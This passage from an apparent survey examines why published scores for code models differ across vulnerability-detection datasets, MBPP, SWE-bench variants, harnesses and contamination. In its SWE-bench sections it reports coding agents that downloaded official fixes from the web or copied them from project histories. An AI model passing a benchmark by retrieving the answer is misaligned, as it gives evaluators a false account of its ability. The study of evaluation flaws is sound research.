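PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80 percent of their text. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, did so for 2.3 percent of the test pairs and labeled both functions safe in 88 percent. GPT-4 reached 12.9 percent when told to reason step by step, compared with 22.7 percent for random guessing. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

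### How much each change contributed

Ding and colleagues changed how they handled duplicates, labels, time order and class balance at once. Of these, they tested only class balance separately, by making errors on vulnerable functions count up to 40 times as much during training. This raised UniXcoder's F1 only slightly, to 24.5 in one setting.

Class balance in the test set also affects F1. If Big-Vul's test set has the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset, 5.8 percent, StarCoder2's published scores imply that it found about 71 percent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 2.2 percent of the safe ones. In PrimeVul's test set, only 2.7 percent of the functions are vulnerable. With the same error rates, this lower share would reduce F1 from 68 to about 56.

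Exact copies explain less of the difference in scores. Copied functions make up 12.7 percent of Big-Vul's vulnerable test examples. Even if StarCoder2 had recognized all of them, removing them would lower its F1 only to about 64.

These two effects account for well under half of the 50 points. Most of the rest must come from the stricter labels, the time order and the different mix of projects. PrimeVul cannot show how much each contributed, because it did not also test the models on a random split of its data.

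### VulEval: random and time-based splits of one dataset

In *VulEval*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on another dataset. They collected 232,239 C and C++ functions from fixes for 4,196 CVE entries and tested 19 detection methods on a random split and a time-based split. The table shows F1 for eight of them. Devign is also the name of a model introduced in the same paper as the Devign dataset.

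| Method | Type | Random split | Time-based split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Fine-tuned | 42.5 | 8.2 |
| PDBERT | Fine-tuned | 41.6 | 9.2 |
| LineVul | Fine-tuned | 40.4 | 4.8 |
| CodeBERT | Fine-tuned | 39.3 | 4.7 |
| Devign | Trained from scratch | 29.7 | 6.8 |
| ChatGPT | Prompted | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| Flawfinder | Fixed rules | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| RATS | Fixed rules | 9.0 | 14.4 |

The seven fine-tuned models lose 32 points on average, while all six prompted models and three of the four rule-based tools gain a little. CodeT5 scores highest on the random split, but RATS, which looks for risky patterns listed by experts, scores highest on the time-based split. The choice of split could therefore change which tool a paper recommends.

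The test sets also differ in class balance. Judging from the scores, about 2.9 percent of the functions in the random test set are vulnerable, compared with about 4.1 percent in the time-based one. A higher share of vulnerable functions makes a high F1 easier to reach, which probably explains the small gains of methods that did not train on the data but cannot explain the losses. Labeling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of 7.8 on the time-based test, and four of the seven fine-tuned models score lower.

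The time-based test may be harsher than everyday use. Wen and colleagues trained on fixes from before 21 March 2018, validated on those from the next four years and tested on fixes from after 21 July 2022. The test code was therefore at least four years newer than the training data, whereas a company could retrain its detector every few months. The two tests also use different functions, a problem Nie and colleagues avoided for code summarization by using a common test set.

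A time-based split can also change the mix of flaws, as it did in the data for *Two Views, One Fix*, a study of flaw repair rather than detection that uses PrimeVul's chronological split. On two other datasets, its new model, GraphT5, had higher similarity scores than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were only prompted. On PrimeVul, the team claims the top BLEU-4 and CodeBLEU scores, but not the top score for exact matches with the programmers' own repairs. This fits the pattern in *VulEval*, where time order hurt trained models most, although the large models may have seen some of the repairs during pre-training.

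### Real-Vul: searching whole projects

People who run a detector on a project want to check all of its code, not just the files changed by past fixes. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. They took the ten projects with the most flaws from Big-Vul and sorted the vulnerable functions in each by the date of the fix. They put the oldest 80 percent in the training set and the rest in the test set. For the other class, they downloaded each project's whole code as it stood just after the last fix in each set. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, which they call "uncertain" rather than safe because some may contain undiscovered flaws.

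LineVul's F1 fell from 90 on Big-Vul to 2 on Real-Vul. Its recall on Real-Vul was 90 percent, but about 99 of every 100 functions it flagged had no known vulnerability.

The share of vulnerable functions fell from 5.8 percent in Big-Vul to 0.12 percent in Real-Vul. By a rough estimate from the published figures, this alone would have lowered LineVul's F1 to about 47. LineVul's error rates also changed, with false alarms rising from about 0.2 percent of safe functions to about 11 percent. The change in error rates alone would have lowered F1 to about 49, and the two changes together lower it to 2.

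The recall is probably too high. Chakraborty and colleagues had trained this version of LineVul on a random 80 percent of Big-Vul, and Real-Vul's vulnerable functions also come from Big-Vul. Most of the vulnerable functions in the test set were therefore probably in the training data, which could be why recall rose from 84 to 90 percent. When the team trained LineVul on Real-Vul's older functions, it flagged practically nothing and had an F1 of 0. When the training data had equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions, F1 reached 20.

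Some figures in the paper contradict each other, so they are a poor basis for ranking the four detectors tested. ReVeal, for example, is listed with a precision of 10 percent and 320,128 false alarms. Those two figures would require about 35,000 correct detections, but the test set has only 1,110 vulnerable functions.

### Running published detectors again

Before these tests, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the four detectors on the datasets from the original papers and mostly got results close to the published ones. The F1 scores of DeepWukong (93) and LineVul (90) were within two points of the published values. IVDetect's precision and recall were also within two points, but its F1 is listed as 24, while its precision and recall imply 48. ReVeal's F1 of 38 was seven points lower than published. The team attributes the differences to the random splits.

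This paper's introduction gives the F1 scores of ReVeal and IVDetect as 78 to 83 percent, but its results table lists those values as AUC, which measures how well a model ranks vulnerable functions above the others. Scores copied from this paper are therefore best checked against its tables.

In a larger reproduction by Steenhoek and colleagues, cited in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025), CodeBERT and a similar model, VulBERTa, stayed below 70 percent accuracy. Researchers usually test both models on Devign, where labeling every function safe gives 54 percent accuracy.

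F1 scores on Big-Vul for LineVul and CodeBERT, the model inside it, vary widely between papers. LineVul's developers reported 91, and Chakraborty and colleagues got 90. The precision and recall that Croft and colleagues measured imply about 84. Ding and colleagues got only 62.9 for CodeBERT, on what they describe as the LineVul developers' split. Preprocessing or training settings may explain the lower score. A new detector that scores 75 would look much better than CodeBERT or much worse than LineVul, depending on which paper's score it was compared with.

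### Labels that change as flaws become known

Sorting the examples by date does not keep later knowledge out of training if the labels were assigned later. Suppose a function was written in 2012 and someone found a flaw in it in 2016. A team training a detector in 2014 would have treated the function as safe. Datasets assembled years later label it vulnerable or leave it out, so the model learns from knowledge that nobody had in 2014.

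Real-Vul splits its data by time, but its training set still depends on information from the test period. Real-Vul removes every function from the uncertain class that matches a known vulnerable one, even if the flaw was fixed only during the test period. A training set built before that period would have included those functions as safe examples.

Paramitha and colleagues rebuilt four datasets year by year to remove this hindsight. Three came from Big-Vul and covered the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the PDF library Poppler. The fourth was a small set from VulDeePecker, an older detector. For each year, they trained five detectors using only the flaws published by then. They tested each detector on other examples from the same period and on examples from the following year.

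Three of the five, CodeBERT, LineVul and ReGVD, found significantly fewer of the next year's flaws, though the differences in precision were not significant. LineVul's precision and recall changed by less than two points on the Linux data, but on VulDeePecker's data precision fell by 48 points and recall by 36. The Linux result shows that a model can perform about as well on later code, at least when it is trained and tested on the same project and the gap is a single year.

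The team expected the detectors to improve each year as the training data grew. In 40 statistical tests (five models, four datasets, precision and recall), they found only one significant upward trend, for VulDeePecker's recall on its own data. However, some of the yearly sets were tiny, such as the 2013 OpenSSL training set, which had 28 functions.

In a further test, they added functions that people believed safe at the time but later found to be vulnerable. Recall stayed the same for most models, but precision dropped because the models flagged many of these functions. A test that uses only the labels available at the time therefore counts some correct detections of unreported flaws as errors.

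### A new series of scores with each cleaned dataset

Each team that cleans up a dataset also creates a new test set. The table compares F1 scores for three models that both Ding and colleagues and Wen and colleagues report, with each model trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Model | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | VulEval, random | VulEval, time-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 8.2 |
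| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 20.9 | 39.3 | 4.7 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 6.3 |

A detector that scores 30 on PrimeVul would be well ahead of all three models there, but its score would look poor next to the Big-Vul column. The best model also depends on the dataset, with UniXcoder ahead on Big-Vul and PrimeVul and CodeT5 ahead on both versions of VulEval.

Ristea and colleagues list 21 vulnerability datasets, ten of them from 2023 or later. They plotted the F1 scores that papers reported on the three most popular datasets and found no significant upward trend. They say that differences in splits and deduplication make these scores hard to compare. Models may therefore have improved without scoring higher, if later papers used stricter tests.

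Switching to a newer dataset does not always get rid of duplicates. Al Atiiq and colleagues excluded Big-Vul and Devign because of their duplicates and wrong labels, and kept four other datasets, including CVEfixes. Ding and colleagues found that under a random split, 18.9 percent of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes had an exact copy in the training set, a higher share than in Big-Vul.

Papers can use different versions of the same dataset even after it has been cleaned and shared. *Two Views, One Fix* compares published methods for repairing vulnerabilities. Those that use Big-Vul together with CVEfixes were tested on 1,090, 1,430, 1,612 or 1,706 examples, and the paper's own test set from the same two sources has 1,496. PrimeVul's original test set contains 695 vulnerable functions, but GraphT5 was tested on 428 PrimeVul examples after preprocessing, and Vul-R2, another repair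 model, was tested on 819.

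## MBPP and SWE-bench Verified: one benchmark name, several task lists and test setups

Researchers score a vulnerability detector by comparing its yes-or-no answer with a label. A model that writes code can be right in many ways, so researchers run its code against tests. Two well-known benchmarks that work this way are MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source projects. Papers that report scores on these benchmarks differ in the task list, the prompt, the agent harness and the machine that runs the tests, but seldom in the data split, because testers usually do not train the models.

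### MBPP: five task lists and many prompts

A Google team released MBPP in 2021 with 974 problems, of which 10 are examples for prompts, 500 are for testing, 90 for validation and 374 for fine-tuning. The team also checked part of the set by hand and published 427 problems with clearer descriptions. EvalPlus, a project that adds stricter tests to existing benchmarks, selected 399 of the checked problems for its own version and later cut the list to 378. An "MBPP" score can therefore be based on 974, 500, 427, 399 or 378 problems.

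The lists are not equally hard. A model that solves 85 percent of the clearly described problems and 50 percent of the vague ones would score 78 percent on a list of 500 with 100 vague problems, and 85 percent on the same list without them. EvalPlus's extra tests lower scores because they catch programs that pass the original tests by luck.

MBPP scores depend on the prompt because the problem descriptions omit details that the tests require. For example, one problem is to find the elements that two lists share, but the required function name, `similar_elements`, appears only in the tests. Unless the prompt includes the tests, a model will almost certainly choose another name and fail. Some teams also put solved problems in the prompt. These examples help most with models not trained to follow instructions, because they show what an answer looks like and where it ends.

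The scorer has to extract the program from the model's reply. Chat models often surround their code with explanations, and running the whole reply as Python gives a syntax error. If a clean-up script misses the code in 10 of 500 replies, the model can lose up to two percentage points because of formatting. MBPP problems also appear in models' training data, though estimates of how many vary widely.

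### SWE-bench and its subsets

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task pairs a resolved GitHub issue with the code change that fixed it. The model starts from the project as it stood before the fix. The scorer then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen, those that failed before the fix and those that already passed. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

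The makers also released SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks. In 2024 software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI published these as SWE-bench Verified and meant it to replace both earlier lists, but some researchers were still using Lite in 2026. The reviewers estimated that a programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for 45.

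Scores on these subsets differ greatly. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested models separately on the 45 hard tasks and on 447 of the others. In its first run with one harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 53 percent of the hard tasks (24 of 45) and 83 percent of the 447 others. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model, solved 24 percent of the hard tasks and 70 percent of the others.

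Some teams save money by using a 50-task subset called SWE-bench Verified mini. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used it to compare design choices for a method that makes repeated attempts cheaper. The baseline samples ten solutions per task from scratch and submits one, while the method restarts some attempts from the middle of earlier ones. The table shows the share of tasks solved, using the same model (Devstral-Small-2) and harness throughout.

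| Method | All 500 tasks | 50-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts from scratch | 63.2% | 52.0% |
| SWE-Replay | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Gain in points | 1.8 | 8.0 |

The baseline scores 11 points lower on the 50-task subset than on the full set. The score on 50 randomly drawn tasks would typically differ from the full-set score by six or seven points, so part of that gap may be chance. The method's gain is more than four times as large on the subset as on the full set, but it amounts to only four tasks. Several of the design choices compared on the subset differ in score by one task, or two points.

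### What a score on 477 tasks implies for all 500

Some published scores for SWE-bench Verified leave out tasks that would not run on the tester's machines. In 2025, OpenAI reported 54.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and said it had omitted 23 of the 500 tasks for this reason. It said the score would be 52.1 percent if they counted as failures.

The opposite assumption gives the upper limit. A score of 54.6 percent on 477 tasks means about 260.4 solved tasks. (The number is not whole, so the score is probably an average over several runs.) If the model had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its full score would be 260.4/500, or 52.1 percent. If it had solved them all, the score would be 283.4/500, or 56.7 percent. In general, a score s on n of the 500 tasks leaves the full score somewhere between

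s · n / 500 and (s · n + 500 − n) / 500

The width of this range depends only on the number of missing tasks. It is 4.6 points for 477 tasks.

Other testers leave out different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 tasks. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for its later models. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks that need a public web service, leaving 492. The table shows what a score of 70 percent would mean on the shorter lists.

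| Tasks in the test | Lowest possible full score | Highest possible full score |
|---|---|---|
| 477 | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| 484 | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| 489 | 68.5% | 70.7% |

Uncertainty about the omitted tasks matters little when comparing GPT-4.1 with its predecessor GPT-4o, which scored far lower, at 33.2 percent. It matters more when models' scores are close. OpenAI later wrote that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, but the first figure is GPT-5's score on 477 tasks and the second is an Anthropic model's score on all 500. Depending on how many of the other 23 tasks GPT-5 would have solved, its full score could be anywhere from 71.5 to 76.1 percent, so the real rise was between about 5 and 9 points.

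Both limits are extreme cases. A task's failure to run on one company's machines is weak evidence of its difficulty, so a model would probably solve some of the omitted tasks and fail others. Leaving tasks out can change a score slightly even when every task runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 422 of the 447 easier tasks in Liu and Han's study with one harness, or 94.4 percent. The same run scores 95.1 percent on the 391 of those tasks that all three harnesses completed.

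### One model, two harnesses

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus its harness. By that definition, a leaderboard ranks combinations of model and harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 52.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 63.2 percent with another. The difference is 52 tasks, a larger gap than the one between many models and their successors.

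Other comparisons show even larger gaps. Liu and Han cite a study in which five harnesses running the same model differ by 27.4 points. One scored 19.1 percent when the researchers connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. An adapter is only the code that passes the task to the harness and collects the answer, yet a poor one can lower a score far more than most differences in harness design.

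Most such comparisons rest on one run per harness. To find out how much of a gap comes from the harness, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with file and search tools, long instructions and automatic trimming of the conversation. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The table shows the share of the easier tasks that each of four models solved. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs.

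| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

No harness is best for every model. In eight of the table's 12 comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the data rule out a difference of more than five points. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over the four models differ by 0.2 points.

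### How much a score changes between identical runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, and an early choice can lead an agent to work through the code differently. Liu and Han cite an experiment that ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores within a setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

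Liu and Han call a task a flip if one run solves it and the other does not. On the 45 hard tasks, two identical runs disagreed on 13 percent of tasks at the median. Two runs in different harnesses also disagreed on 13 percent.

A simple calculation turns flips into points. Suppose two identical runs disagree on a share f of n tasks, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

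√(f / n)

With 45 tasks and f = 0.13, this is 5.4 points, so identical setups will sometimes differ by 10 points or more. With 500 tasks and the same f, it is 1.6 points. For example, in the first round on the study's 45 hard tasks, the model HY4-Preview solved 26 with mini-SWE-agent and 21 with OpenCode, a difference of 11 points. In the second round, it solved 24 with each.

Changing the harness can change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 10 points even though it flips no more tasks than a rerun, partly because the flip rate ignores which harness each flip favours. If 65 of 500 tasks flip, the flip rate is 13 percent. The score changes by 0.2 points if those flips divide 33 to 32 between the harnesses, but by 10.2 points if they divide 58 to 7, so only the solve rates can show whether one harness is better.

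The effect also depends on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hard tasks it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, over two runs each. Averaging over models hides both effects, so a 10-point gap for one older model is consistent with an average gap near zero for seven newer ones.

Chance could explain some of the 10.4 points but probably not all, because the largest spread in the ten-run experiment was smaller. Liu and Han's weakest model did best on the hard tasks with the plainest harness, solving 15 and 13 of them with mini-SWE-agent against 10 or 11 with the others. This is evidence against the idea that older models needed a more elaborate harness and newer ones do not.

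Whether a model is tested in the harness it was trained on may matter more. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Their own study did not include an OpenAI model or OpenAI's harness, Codex, where other testers have found large gaps.

### The machine that runs the tests

A correct solution can fail because a software package is missing, a test needs the internet or a time limit is too short. The simplest check for these problems is to score the known-correct solution, which should always pass.

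Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran this check on their own scorer for SWE-bench Lite. They wrote the scorer because they wanted a score after each of four rounds of revision, and the official software gives only one at the end. It rejected the known-correct solution on 23 of 50 sampled tasks, for five separate reasons. Without the check, a model that solves 60 percent of tasks would have scored about 32 percent, because only 27 of the 50 tasks could be passed.

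They fixed the two causes that affected several tasks and rebuilt the sample with 55 tasks. The new sample favours projects that their scorer handles well, and they think it is probably easier than the rest of the benchmark. Rebuilding the sample therefore introduced another difference from everybody else's results.

They also used a lenient rule that counts a task as solved if at least 60 percent of its tests pass. The table compares this rule with SWE-bench's own. The ranges cover three versions of the experiment, which differ in what information the model received about its last attempt.

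| Model | At least 60% of tests pass | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 85–89% | 71–75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44–49% | 29–38% |

Sonnet leads by a wide margin under both rules, but comparing its 85 percent with a normal SWE-bench score would overstate its performance by about 14 points.

Resource limits also affect scores. Liu and Han link OpenCode's lower score with Qwen3.8-27B to replies that reached the maximum output length, after which OpenCode, unlike the other harnesses, does not let the model continue. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits at the same time. Scores rose significantly, so its results from before and after that month are not comparable.

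Internet access can make the benchmark meaningless because the projects are public and the fix for each issue is on GitHub. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71 percent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. An agent can also find the fix offline if the project's version history is still on the machine.

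### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, the company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, which is 82 tasks or about a sixth of the whole benchmark:

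- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5 percent):** They reject correct solutions that differ from the original in some detail. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. This is the same trap as the missing function names in MBPP.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8 percent):** They check behaviour that the issue does not describe. One change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
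- **Other faults (5.1 percent).**

The 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the full benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3. Faults are probably rarer among the other 362 tasks, which the study did not audit.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details that a model could know only from its training data. For at least some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 knew the right answers and could have leaked them in its questions, a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published ones. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some tasks in training, but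 OpenAI doesn't report how many.

The two problems make each other worse because a narrow test favors a model that recalls the expected name over a capable model that has never seen the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning which Django version introduced it.

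Later scores support this concern. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, last updated in September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0 percent. If that run covered all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks with serious faults. It may have passed some of these by guessing names from the project's conventions, but recall is the more likely explanation where the required name is arbitrary. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. The top three entries on its page are within 0.8 points, or four tasks, of each other, which is less than the usual difference between two runs of the same setup.

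Faulty tests can also be too lenient. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined attempts that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. One language model looked for requirements in the task description that an attempt might have missed, and wrote new tests for them. Yao and colleagues kept a test only if the official solution passed it and a second model confirmed that the description called for the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing attempts, 1,545 failed at least one new test, which lowers the solve rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

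That method can only lower a score, because it rechecks only the solutions that passed. OpenAI's audit mostly found correct solutions that the tests reject. A benchmark's tests can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones, and the two corrections cannot simply be added to a published score, because they affect different tasks and different models.

### Tasks newer than the model

One remedy for contamination is a time-based split, which tests a model only on tasks that appeared after its training cut-off. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming contest problems and records their release dates so that users can choose a date window, and the score depends on the window they choose.

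Suppose model A's training data ends in March and model B's ends in September. Both solve 50 percent of problems they have not seen and 70 percent of problems they have seen. A benchmark adds the same number of problems each month.

| Window | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| April to December | 50% | 63% |
| October to December | 50% | 50% |

In the longer window, B leads by 13 points only because its training data covers six of the nine months. A comparison is fair if the window starts after the training cut-off of every model compared. Each new model moves that start date forward, so the older models need new scores on the new window.

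Even when neither model has seen any of the problems, two papers' scores are comparable only if the problems come from the same time window. Contest problems vary in difficulty from month to month, so a model that scores 50 percent on the spring's problems may score 40 percent on the autumn's. If two papers use different windows, a reader cannot tell whether the lower score reflects a weaker model or harder problems.

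Using recent tasks does not remove every advantage. Even when a Django bug report is new to the model, the model has already seen most of Django's code. An agent with internet access can also look up a fix published after the training data ended.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and Scale holds 858 in reserve. The public projects have licences that require anyone who distributes modified code to share it under the same terms, which Scale expects will discourage companies from training on them. Most published scores are for the 731 public tasks.

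OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some of these are too strict and others accept incomplete work, so subtracting the estimate from 100 percent does not give the maximum honest score.

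The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

Scale's public leaderboard mixes results from different test setups. Some entries ran with a cost cap and at most 50 turns, while others had no cost cap and 250 turns. Five of the 25 entries, including the top four, used mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5 scores 23.3 percent in the page's introduction and 41.8 percent in its table, most likely because the table's run had looser limits. The newer GPT-5.2 scores 29.9 percent in the table, 12 points below GPT-5, probably more because of different settings than because it is a worse model.

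OpenAI writes that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score in Scale's introduction. The same model later scored 18.5 points higher, so up to a third of the 57-point rise may come from changes in the test setup.

Scale prints a margin of error beside each score. For GPT-5.4 it is 3.56 points, which is what the standard formula gives for a single run on 731 tasks. This margin covers how much the score would vary with a different sample of 731 similar tasks, but not the effect of changing the harness or limits.

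In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested models in one harness, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. CAIS also hid each project's version history and blocked GitHub. The table compares its scores for two models with those from Scale and the models' developers.

| Source and harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | 57.7 | 53.4 |
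| Scale Labs, mini-SWE-agent | 59.1 | 51.9 |
| CAIS, Terminus-2 | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| CAIS, Codex | 54.7 | |

GPT-5.4 leads in the first two rows and trails by six points in the third. Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent both rely on the command line, yet GPT-5.4 scores 8.6 points lower with Terminus-2 than with mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 4.8 points higher. Using the same type of harness is therefore not enough to make scores comparable. CAIS blocks access to the version history and GitHub, which may explain part of GPT-5.4's lower score.

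CAIS also ran smaller versions of GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4 percent with Terminus-2 and 52.1 percent with Codex, close to the 52.4 percent that OpenAI reports. The gap between harnesses was largest for GPT-5, at 25 points. All these models did better in their developer's harness, which fits the idea that training on a harness's records helps a model in that harness. CAIS reports giving each task 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes, but it did not test other limits.

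Newer benchmarks have adopted some of the missing checks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduced 100 tasks written by engineers. Before any model runs, each task's reference solution must score 1 and the untouched project must score 0. Pigott ran seven models five times each in one harness and found no significant difference between the top two, Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7 percent. These scores are not comparable with SWE-bench solve rates because they include partial credit. Pigott published only 24 of the tasks to limit contamination.

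Even well-maintained benchmarks get new versions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares results on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter grading.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
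| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 falls from third place to last among these six. The top two keep their places, but their lead over Grok 4.7 grows from 6 or 7 points to at least 14. A paper that cites "FrontierCode" without the version could place Grok 4.7 just behind the leaders or far behind them.

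## What a comparison inside one paper shows and what it does not

A team that runs all its models under one evaluation protocol avoids the mismatches in the seven cases within its own paper. How far its result applies elsewhere depends on how much the scores and the ranking of the models change under a different protocol. The table gives one example from each case.

| Case | What differed | Example of the effect | Order of the models |
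|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Test files with or without copies in the training set | Accuracy of a simple neural model: 55.1 or 49.1 | Held in the one comparison made |
| Code summarization | Version of BLEU | Deepcom: 12.14 to 40.18 | Held, except that CodeNN and Astattgru swapped |
| Summarization and method naming | Random or cross-project split | BLEU of the Transformer: 58.1 or 14.1 | Held for summaries, reversed for method names |
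| CodeSearchNet search | Queries, candidate pool and scoring method | MRR of GraphCodeBERT: 0.774 or 0.713 | Top five held, bottom three changed places |
| BigCloneBench | Functionalities seen or not seen in training | F1 of CodeGrid: 97.8 or 66.7 | CodeGrid fell from first of three to last |
| Vulnerability detection | Random or time-based split | F1 of CodeT5: 42.5 or 8.2 | CodeT5 lost first place to a rule-based tool |
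| Issue fixing | Agent harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 52.8 or 63.2 percent | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed places on SWE-bench Pro |

Scores changed a lot in every case. Even GraphCodeBERT's drop of 0.061, one of the smaller effects, is three times its lead over CodeBERT in the full-pool test.

The order of the models was less consistent. It mostly held when a change affected all models in much the same way, as changes to the BLEU version and the preprocessing did. It changed when the new protocol removed something that only some models depended on, such as familiar method names for code2vec or training examples from the same period for vulnerability detectors. The BigCloneBench reversal is less certain than the others because CodeGrid's first place is based on scores from three separate papers.

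### What the result supports

When a team runs models A and B itself and A scores higher, the result shows only that A did better under that protocol and with that tuning. Gundersen and colleagues would call A the better model only if its lead over the previous best model is statistically significant and every model got the same resources for tuning and computing.

Even then, the claim covers only one protocol. It doesn't settle what readers usually want to know, which is whether model A beats the models in other papers, whether and by how much it would lead in a different test, and whether they should use it.

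### Setting the score beside another paper's

Scores from two papers can agree well if both used the same data and scoring code. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, reran 11 detectors on the datasets from the original papers and report results generally within two points of the published ones. Among the exceptions, SySeVR's F1 fell from 90 to 86 and ReVeal's accuracy fell from 63 to 53. ReVeal's developers confirmed that the new run had fixed a data leak in their paper.

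Scores from different papers can't be compared when the papers share only the name of a metric or dataset, as with the published BLEU scores of Deepcom and Astattgru or the leaderboard that mixes two CodeSearchNet tests.

### Leading under another protocol

Gundersen and colleagues call a result interpretation-reproducible if independent researchers reach the same conclusion with a different analysis, such as using F1 instead of the error rate. The results for the four summarization models, which kept the same order under 16 preprocessing combinations, come close to this standard, and so do the results for the pre-trained models on CodeSearchNet.

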